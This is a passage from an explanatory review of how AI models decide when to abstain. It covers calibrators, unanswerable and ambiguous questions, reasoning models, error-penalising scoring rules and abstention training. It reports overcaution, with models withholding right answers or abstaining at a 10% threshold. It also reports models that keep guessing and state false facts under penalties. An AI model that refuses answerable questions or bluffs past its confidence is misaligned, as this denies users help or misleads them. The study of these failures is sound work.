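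This follows from the distinction between calibration and ranking ability. Suppose a model's answers to out-of-domain questions are right 60% of the time when scored 0.8 and 45% of the time when scored 0.6. The scores are much too high, but they still rank the better answers first, so the inflation doesn't hurt the risk-coverage curve if all the questions are out-of-domain. If the test set also includes SQuAD questions, the out-of-domain answers scored 0.8 are wrongly ranked above SQuAD answers scored 0.6, which are right 80% of the time.

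A developer who chose a threshold of 0.6 on SQuAD would expect at least 80% of the answers to be right, but if the system received only unfamiliar questions, many of its answers would have only about a 50% chance of being right. The risk-coverage curve does not show this failure, because it includes every possible threshold. Coverage at 80% accuracy does not show it either, because it uses the best threshold for the test set, which can only be found with labelled test questions. The 56.1% therefore measures how well the calibrator ranks the mixture, not whether a developer who has never seen the unfamiliar questions could set a threshold that achieves 80% accuracy on them.

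### When samples of the new domain are available

If the developer can get 2,000 labelled questions from the test domain itself, retraining BERT on them works better than using them to train a calibrator. Maximum softmax probability had an AURC of 16.4 after retraining, compared with 17.9 for the calibrator. When the questions came from a different outside dataset, the calibrator did better, with an AURC of 18.5 compared with 19.6 for retraining.

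Differences in accuracy explain the reversal. Adding 2,000 questions from one outside dataset to BERT's training data raised average accuracy on the other outside datasets only from 39% to 41%. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the added ones, average accuracy rose to 53%, and on SearchQA it rose from 18% to 60%. A calibrator cannot correct wrong answers, so it cannot produce these gains.

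A developer with enough new labelled questions could retrain the model on some and train a calibrator on the rest. The experiment shows only which use is better for a fixed sample of about 2,000 questions.

### How unknown the unknown questions were

The calibrator beat maximum softmax probability for all 20 pairs of datasets, but by very different amounts. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web page snippets as passages, helped each other most. NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, also helped with both. None of the datasets helped much with HotpotQA, probably because only HotpotQA required combining several facts. So the method works best when the developer has roughly guessed what the unfamiliar questions will look like.

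The accuracy measure was also harsh, because an answer counted as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident errors with NewsQA as the known dataset and TriviaQA as the unknown one. In 62% of them, BERT had given a valid alternative or a slightly longer or shorter span that should have counted as right. With HotpotQA as the unknown dataset, the figure was 34%.

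They drew these samples from the 1,000 most overconfident errors, so the percentages do not apply to errors in general. But confident errors have the greatest effect on coverage at strict accuracy targets, so the reported coverage at 90% accuracy is probably too low for every method. This may affect the comparison between methods less, because all the methods that left BERT unchanged used the same answers, marked in the same way.

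Some apparent mistakes in the other direction, where the system declined a question that BERT had answered correctly, were also reasonable. In a quarter of the TriviaQA cases examined, the passage didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. In 65% of the HotpotQA cases, the right answer was the only plausible one in the passage, which suggests that BERT had found it without combining facts as the question was meant to require. A low confidence score is defensible in both situations, even though it reduces coverage.

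### Later tests

In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) compared several models and confidence scores on language tasks. They also proposed error regularization, an addition to training that improves the answering model's own confidence estimates with little extra computation. This method needs no second model, but it requires retraining the answering model, which someone who can only send it questions cannot do.

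In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, however, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) found that no method they tested consistently beat maximum softmax probability by a considerable margin. They tested calibrators, dropout and training that discourages extreme probabilities, using BERT-base on 17 datasets. These covered question answering, duplicate detection (whether two sentences mean the same) and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

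On familiar data most methods helped slightly. Dropout, for example, lowered AURC on the inference datasets by an average of 0.28 points. On unfamiliar data the average improvement was 0.08 points. On adversarial data, which are designed to mislead models that rely on superficial cues, every method did worse than maximum softmax probability. Dropout raised AURC by 1.76 points on duplicate detection, and calibrators by 1.27 points on inference.

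On DNLI, a dataset of dialogue sentences, the model was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence followed from the other, but only 76% of the time when it predicted "neutral". The calibrators, which used the predicted label as a feature, made their largest gains by lowering their confidence in "neutral" answers. But "neutral" may not be the least reliable label on another dataset. A more elaborate calibrator, which used the whole input text instead of a few features, made selection worse in nearly every test.

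These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because the experiments differ in two respects. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data, and they reported results separately for familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial test data rather than for a mixture. Kamath and colleagues had also found that their calibrator had almost no advantage on test sets of one kind. The 2022 study therefore doesn't test Kamath and colleagues' main claim, which concerns mixed test sets and calibrators trained with some outside data. But it does show that a learned confidence score can be worse than the one the model already provides, and that a method's success on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another. For example, dropout was the best method for duplicate detection, but a simple calibrator beat it on inference.

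Both sets of experiments used BERT-base, which is tiny by the standards of 2026 and can only select a stretch of text or a label. A large language model learns from such a broad collection of text that it has no source dataset in the way that BERT had SQuAD. But a probe or calibrator attached to the model still learns from particular labelled questions, and its scores could be misleading on other kinds.

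To show that such a score transfers, researchers also have to rule out improvements in the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that the apparent advantage of abstention training in language models came largely from better answers and less from better decisions about when to abstain. They compare this with a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that image classifiers trained to reject can improve because they classify better. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Gu and Hopkins that proposed additional measures to separate the quality of confidence scores from the accuracy of the model. The 2020 calibrator experiment avoided the problem by keeping BERT's answers fixed. A similar test for a large language model would train the confidence score on one dataset, apply it to another and compare it with a simple score for the same answers.

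## Questions the model cannot answer and questions nobody can

The questions in Kamath and colleagues' main experiment were meant to be answerable from their passages, so when the system abstained, a better reader could usually have answered. People also ask questions that no reader could answer, because the text lacks the answer, the question is unclear or nobody knows. For such questions, "I don't know" is often not the best reply.

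The table gives an example of each reason for withholding a direct answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) generated questions like the first one from the update history of the video game *Minecraft*. The others are based on examples in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

| Reason | Question | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | How many armour points does copper horse armour give in *Minecraft*? (The answer is 4, but the item is newer than the model.) | "I don't have information about that item." |
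| The supplied text lacks the answer | What does the University of Chicago hold every February? (The passage doesn't mention February.) | "The passage doesn't say." |
| The question is ambiguous | When is the last time we missed the NCAA tournament? | "Which team do you mean?" |
| The question lacks needed information | The vet prescribed my dog 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? | "5 mg per kilogram of body weight. How much does she weigh?" |
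| The question has a false premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | "He didn't. Mark Twain wrote it." |
| Nobody knows | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | "The organizers haven't chosen a host yet." |

A newer model may be able to answer the question about copper horse armour, so it makes sense to pass it on. Yang and colleagues train models to hand such questions to a stronger system before attempting them. But no model can give the dog's weight unless the owner supplies it.

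Wen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They treat human values as a separate ground for refusal and otherwise use two functions that range from 0 to 1. The function a(x) measures how far anyone could answer the query x, and c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in its answer y. The system abstains completely if either function is 0, and its designer decides how to combine values in between.

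### Redefining the right answer

Chow's rule uses the probability that the system's answer is right, so it requires a question that has a right answer. The question about copper horse armour has one, so the rule applies to it directly.

Chow's rule applies to the February question only if "the passage doesn't say" counts as a correct answer, with its own class and posterior probability. If that probability is 0.9 and the penalty for rejection is 0.2, the system should give this answer under the rule. If the probability is 0.5 and an event in the passage has a probability of 0.45, the system should abstain, because it is too uncertain whether the passage contains the answer. A test that only checks whether the system named an event would score both outcomes the same.

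Similarly, the right answer to the Orwell question has to be a correction, and the right answer about the dog's dose has to be a request for her weight or a formula that includes it. The Olympics question partly fits the original rule, since a forecaster could give each country a probability of hosting. But nobody can grade a guess before the organizers decide, so tests count "not chosen yet" as right.

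### SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang applied this redefinition to reading comprehension in 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD. The added questions are adversarial, meaning their writers tried to make them look answerable. The passage for one of them, the February question, describes a scavenger hunt every May and a winter festival every January, so a system that matches the question loosely to the text will find a plausible wrong answer.

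Kamath and colleagues tested whether recognizing unanswerable questions is the same skill as selective prediction. They trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 instead of the original SQuAD and repeated their domain-shift experiment. AURC changed from 18.47 to 18.38 with the calibrator and from 20.54 to 20.81 with maximum softmax probability. Training on unanswerable questions therefore had almost no effect on how well the system chose which answers to release.

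They then tried the reverse, using a low confidence score as a sign that a SQuAD 2.0 question was unanswerable. Even at the best threshold, exact-match accuracy was only 54.0% with the calibrator and 53.1% with maximum softmax probability. The majority baseline, which calls every question unanswerable, scored 48.9%. A perfect detector would have scored about 90%, since BERT answers about 81% of ordinary SQuAD questions correctly.

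BERT's output format explains much of this failure. A model trained on the original SQuAD assigns all its probability to answers in the passage, leaving none for "not here", as with the ink blot that belonged to no class. The experiment shows that such a model's score detects unanswerable questions poorly. A score trained for the purpose might do better.

### Questions with several meanings

A model can be unsure what a question means as well as what the answer is. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, write the probability of an answer a to a question q as a sum over its possible meanings d:

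P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) × P(d | q)

Suppose the question "Where does the new fallout game take place?" could equally well refer to two games in the *Fallout* series. A model that knows both settings would give each a probability of 0.5. A model that understands a question but can't decide between two answers would also give each 0.5. But the first model should ask which game the user means, while the second should say that it is unsure.

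AmbigQA contains search queries that people judged ambiguous, along with their possible meanings and answers. Cole and colleagues asked Google's PaLM model to state an interpretation of each question and then answer it. They compared two measures of the model's confidence, the likelihood of its output and the share of ten sampled answers that matched its main answer, which is called repetition.

| Questions | Confidence score | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
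|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous search queries | Likelihood | 0.84 | 44.2% |
| Unambiguous search queries | Repetition | 0.83 | 45.4% |
| AmbigQA | Likelihood | 0.73 | 17.4% |
| AmbigQA | Repetition | 0.82 | 26.2% |

The repetition and likelihood scores were about equally good on clear questions, but repetition was much better on ambiguous ones. For a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, coverage on AmbigQA was 52.9% with repetition and 27.3% with likelihood. Part of the gap may arise because stating an interpretation makes the output longer, which lowers its likelihood.

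In these results, an answer counts as right if it fits any of the listed meanings. A stricter rule required the answer to fit the meaning closest to the model's own interpretation, which lowered PaLM's coverage with repetition from 26.2% to 20.6%. Neither rule tests whether the model chose the meaning the user intended.

The scores were poor at detecting ambiguity. The best method correctly classified 58% of questions as ambiguous or unambiguous, while labeling every question ambiguous would have been correct for 53%. Cole and colleagues suggest that almost every query is somewhat ambiguous out of context. Someone who asks "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually wants to know the country, but a fan in the host country may want to know the cities.

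### Testing many kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models, all since superseded, on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. The benchmark leaves out harmful requests, so it measures abstention rather than refusal. The researchers made some mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. In one of these problems, models were asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall. They were not given the ladder's length but still had four answers to choose from.

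The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains. A small language model labeled each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Clarifying questions and corrections also counted as abstentions, so a bare "I don't know" scored the same as a helpful correction.

Qwen2.5-32B had the highest average recall, 71%, followed by GPT-4o with 69%. Model size made little difference. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had recalls of 66%, 64% and 68%. Recall varied much more between datasets, from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions to close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Average recall is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will handle a particular kind of question.

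### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long workings before their final answer, and developers often train them with rewards for correct answers. One might expect the extra work to help them notice that a problem lacks information. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models from which they were made:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
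| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from it | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, even though accuracy rose. On the ladder problem, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, tried several lengths and then chose one of the four options.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect. When the reasoning ended or ran out of space, the researchers added the words "Final Answer", which could push a model towards giving one. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model they could not control in this way, had a recall of 66%, and raising its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. The researchers suspected that rewards for correct answers caused the effect, but in another family of models, where they could test each training stage, the stage with such rewards lowered average recall by only one or two points.

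Later studies mostly confirm the main finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models on questions from AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing, and the models could end their answers however they chose. The reasoning versions still did worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 abstained less on robot tasks at higher reasoning levels. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) found a smaller effect from merely asking models to reason step by step, with abstention accuracy falling by an average of 2.6% across existing methods.

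In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur and colleagues switched thinking on and off in 13 models and asked about additions to *Minecraft* that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. When the models had no access to documents, thinking significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them and increased it in none. But many of the lost abstentions became denials. Asked about copper horse armour, for example, Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognized and would give 0 points.

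Thakur and colleagues count replies such as "there is no such thing" as errors because someone could have added the item after the model was trained. Whether thinking makes models worse at abstaining depends partly on this choice, since the result changed when they counted denials as abstentions. The result also varied between models when they supplied relevant but outdated documents.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty. However, recall measures how often a model abstains under one set of conditions, so it can fall when a model still notices the problem but is less willing to abstain. Three findings support this explanation. A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models needed at most about a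 quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to say so.

Doubts expressed in a model's reasoning are an unreliable signal, though. When the judge read the reasoning along with the final answer, recall rose but precision fell, because models also express doubt about questions they can answer. Strong reasoning and abstention seem compatible. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), training on questions with missing premises did not reduce performance on hard mathematics.

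### Can one confidence threshold serve every case?

A developer may prefer to use a single threshold and ignore why a question is difficult. The case for this rests on four premises:

1. A direct answer would be wrong in every case where the system should withhold it.
2. The confidence score is low whenever a direct answer would be wrong.
3. The cost of withholding an answer, relative to the cost of an error, is the same in every case.
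4. Once the system has withheld the answer, it has done its job.

The first premise holds for Orwell, since any date would be wrong. It is doubtful for ambiguous questions, where an answer can be right under one meaning and wrong under another. A guess can also be right without justification. *DeclineCraft* includes questions on whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. Assuming that they do may give the right answer, but Thakur and colleagues want the model to abstain because nothing it has seen establishes this. Chow's rule doesn't require such evidence. If similar guesses are right 95% of the time and the threshold is 80%, the system answers. A defender of the single threshold can reasonably accept that result, provided the user wants the most likely answer rather than a documented one.

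The SQuAD 2.0 experiment is strong evidence that the second premise is false for ordinary confidence scores. It doesn't rule out a better score, trained on all these kinds of questions to predict whether a knowledgeable judge would accept a direct answer. But such a score would need examples of each kind, and the large differences between datasets in AbstentionBench suggest that success on one dataset would not guarantee success on another.

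The third premise fails here as it did for small and large cheques. Asking for the dog's weight takes one short message and may prevent an overdose. Withholding a probable answer to a trivia question when no better source is available is a greater loss relative to the harm of an error. A developer could keep one threshold by adjusting the score for the losses from abstaining and from error, but would then have to work out those losses for each kind of question.

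The fourth premise is the weakest. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) argues that "I don't know" is safer than an invented answer but often less helpful than asking for the missing fact or giving a conditional answer, such as a dose per kilogram. A threshold could still determine whether to give a direct answer, and a separate component could choose what to say otherwise. But that component would have to identify why the answer was withheld, which the single threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

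## Scoring rules that make "I don't know" worth saying

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that this scoring is why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, despite extensive work on the problem. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

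### Why guessing persists

On an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess scores higher on average than a blank.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards (public rankings of models). They include MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" may get only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some invented facts may get 5 or 6.

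The last step is that developers use such scores to choose between training data, model designs and algorithms. A change that makes a model admit ignorance more often tends to lower its accuracy, so developers have a reason to reject it. A few specialized hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. This step has the least evidence. Google and OpenAI report results on many of these benchmarks, but the survey cannot show how companies decide which model to release.

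Kalai and colleagues trace language models' false statements to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from random false ones. Under certain conditions, a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in an equal mix of the two.

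Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. For facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, and the argument about marking is meant to explain why it still guesses.

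### Writing the threshold into the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks and adding an instruction to each question to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident. The instruction would also include the points for a right answer, an error and "I don't know".

This puts Chow's rule into the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses λ = τ/(1 − τ) points, as in the exam with negative marking. The examiner sets the penalty for errors that Chow's rule requires, and the model has to estimate the probability that its answer is right.

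The 2025 paper gives penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The second penalty should be 3, which is 0.75/0.25; a penalty of 2 belongs with a threshold of two thirds. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though it has been instructed to abstain. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct penalty of 3.

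For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the best choice changes as follows:

| Stated threshold | Error penalty | Average score of a guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | guess |
| 75% | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | abstain |
| 90% | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | abstain |

The 2026 version mostly uses a scale on which an error earns 0 and abstaining earns τ. At a threshold of 75%, "I don't know" is worth 0.75 points and the guess 0.6. This scale leads to the same decisions, and Kalai and colleagues find it easier to understand.

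Examiners have long penalized errors, but they have rarely stated the penalty in the questions they give language models. A model cannot adjust to an unstated penalty, so the examiner's choice of penalty partly determines which model wins. If the question states the penalty, the same model can in principle be the best at every confidence threshold. To do so, it needs what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, which means answering when its chance of being right is above the given threshold and abstaining otherwise. Examiners can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence score.

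### Counting right, wrong and withheld answers

Some tests already record abstentions separately. SimpleQA, published in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, and its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. But people often quote only the accuracy, although SimpleQA was not meant to be reported that way.

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The first answered almost every question and had an error rate of over three quarters. The second made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the question stated the marking scheme, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model. The earlier lead of o4-mini therefore came from its willingness to guess rather than from knowing more.

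AA-Omniscience, a newer test of factual knowledge, comes from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models. It produces three figures:

- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that the model does not get right. Abstaining lowers it.
- The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as 0.

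The index therefore has an error penalty of 1, which implies a threshold of 50%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above 0, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

By autumn 2026 the leading scores were much higher. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its score and accuracy together imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave no full answer to the remaining 10%. Its selective risk was thus about 24%, and its hallucination rate, the share of questions it got wrong among those it did not answer correctly, was about 69%.

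Small differences between the leaders may not mean much, since an earlier Artificial Analysis list, from September, had Fable 5.1 at 43 rather than 46. The lowest hallucination rate in that list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. This very small model presumably knows few of the answers, so it must have abstained on nearly all the other questions. The hallucination rate alone would make it look like the most reliable model.

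### What models do when told the penalty

Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA. They first asked the questions without mentioning a marking scheme. They then tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds the two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the paper's rounded scores with error penalties of 0 and 1.

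| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds but lowered its accuracy by 7 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With an error penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty.

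Stating the penalty in the question helped on its own, because the models adjusted to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The check also raised scores slightly when the stated penalty was 0, but in that case it picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so the gain doesn't measure the value of abstaining.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were negative, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that less than 75% of the released answers were right, so each model must have released some answers that had less than a 75% chance of being right.

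### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A stated threshold can work only if a model's confidence influences whether it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for this influence in GPT-4o and three other models. They gave each of 1,000 SimpleQA questions four answer options. In the first round the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, calibrated on other questions. In the second round the models could also abstain.

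A model's confidence in the first round strongly predicted whether it abstained in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as that of the other explanations tested, which included the question's topic and how easily a search could find relevant information. The models' verbal ratings of their own confidence also helped predict abstention, although these ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

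Kumaran and colleagues looked for a causal effect by changing the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, as it ran. They calculated the average difference between its hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

This evidence may be weaker than it seems. They selected the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The difference they added could therefore represent willingness to answer as much as confidence that the answer is right. They also intervened only on Gemma, so the evidence for GPT-4o is correlational.

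In the final round, the prompt told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if it was below a stated threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model should abstain at a 10% threshold only if it suspects that all the options are wrong.

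### Announcing payoffs

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives models payoffs instead of a threshold. Its prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average. This is more than 0.4 when p is above 0.7, so the payoffs imply a threshold of 70%.

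Whenever a model abstained, Zong and colleagues made it give its best guess, to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts. The last column gives the score for each set of results under the announced payoffs.

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors withheld | Right answers kept | Average payoff |
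|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% | −0.05 |
| "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.34 |

Zong and colleagues consider the second prompt too cautious because it withholds more than half of the right answers. To measure how well abstentions target errors, they add the last two percentages before the payoff and subtract 100%. I-CALM does better on this measure, with 44% against 35%. But under its own payoffs, I-CALM scores lower than the simpler prompt, and lower than the 0.40 the model would get by always abstaining. The announced payoffs made the model more cautious, but not cautious enough to maximize its score.

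The simpler prompt is hard to control, though. With it, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered only 0.2% of questions. Averaged over three models, I-CALM targeted errors 28.7% better than a threshold on stated confidence when both answered the same share of questions, although the threshold did better for GPT-5 mini.

Zong and colleagues found that changing the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect on the models' choices. Even a perfect decision-maker would show some of this effect, because raising the reward from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the implied threshold from 70% to 80%. The error penalty would have to double from 1 to 2 to produce the same change.

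### Mentioning abstention and stating a number

A prompt that states a threshold also reminds the model that it may abstain. Moon separated the effect of the threshold from that of the reminder in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. This higher rate does not show that the models were obeying the threshold, because with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

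One of the models made inconsistent decisions across thresholds on up to 40% of the questions, for example by abstaining at one threshold but answering at a higher one. A model with a fixed confidence in each answer would never do this if it followed the rule.

The models may have been unable to tell how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this explanation by showing them one of their own answers and stating the probability that it was correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being right should pass a threshold of 50% and fail one of 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

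Moon's experiments cover open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they do not contradict the finding that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they show that an abstention rate at a single threshold is poor evidence that a model follows the threshold. A test has to vary the threshold and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

### Objections

One objection is that someone has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the question and the user. Inventing a meaning for an acronym is less serious than inventing a lift's capacity. They argue that stating the threshold makes the marking fair even if the number is arbitrary, and that examiners can test several thresholds.

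Stating a confidence threshold works for a benchmark, but real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks how much weight a lift can hold expects the assistant to recognize the danger of a wrong answer without being told the penalty for one. OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0% and 100%. So a model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still answer too often or too rarely in ordinary conversation.

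Penalties might also reward excessive caution. At a penalty of 9, a program that never answers would have outscored all four leading models in the SimpleQA experiment, though it would be useless. But unnecessary abstention still lowers a model's score. At a threshold of 75%, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, an answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, while abstaining scores 0. The program that never answers also scores 0 under plain accuracy, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71. Unlike a hallucination rate alone, results at several penalties, including 0, therefore show when a model abstains too much.

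Marking may not explain the guessing at all. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, describes evaluation methods as only part of the reason hallucinations persist, and not as a direct cause. On SimpleQA, when the prompt didn't mention marking, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about 33%. Their developers face much the same leaderboards, so other training choices must matter a great deal.

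Opus 4.5's results also show the penalty for caution that Kalai and colleagues describe. Its accuracy was 37% by default and 46% when the prompt told it always to guess, so caution lowered its score on the usual measure by about nine points. That gives developers a real incentive to train models to guess, but it doesn't prove that any developer responded to it.

Models largely kept guessing even when the question announced a penalty for errors, though one might expect them to stop if the marking were the only reason they guessed. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake at a threshold of 10%, declining questions it should have answered. One possible explanation is that developers had already shaped these models with tests that reward guessing, and one line in a prompt cannot undo this. But models that misjudge their own confidence could produce similar results. A model that wrongly puts its chance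 of being right at 95% will answer even at a penalty of 9, where the threshold is 90%. Telling the two explanations apart requires training the same model with and without a penalty for errors.

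## Training language models to say "I don't know"

Stating an error penalty in the prompt made leading models abstain more, though not enough. Developers can also train models to abstain, which moves the decision to abstain or answer into the model's parameters.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples, can make a model guess more. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on 8,000 trivia questions with reference answers. The model very likely didn't know roughly a quarter of those answers. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered 88% of 1,000 other questions, all of which it had answered correctly before. The researchers suspect that training on unknown facts teaches a model to produce an answer whether or not it knows one.

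### Labels from the model's own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to ask the model the training questions, make "I don't know" the target answer for those it gets wrong, and fine-tune it on the result.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each question once. Their main version keeps the reference answer, even where the model was wrong, and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, so the output is closer to a confidence score than to an abstention. A variant replaces the answer itself. They measured the main version by average precision, which is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. On factual questions about subjects outside the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 77 with this method and 64 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 75 with the method and 78 without it.

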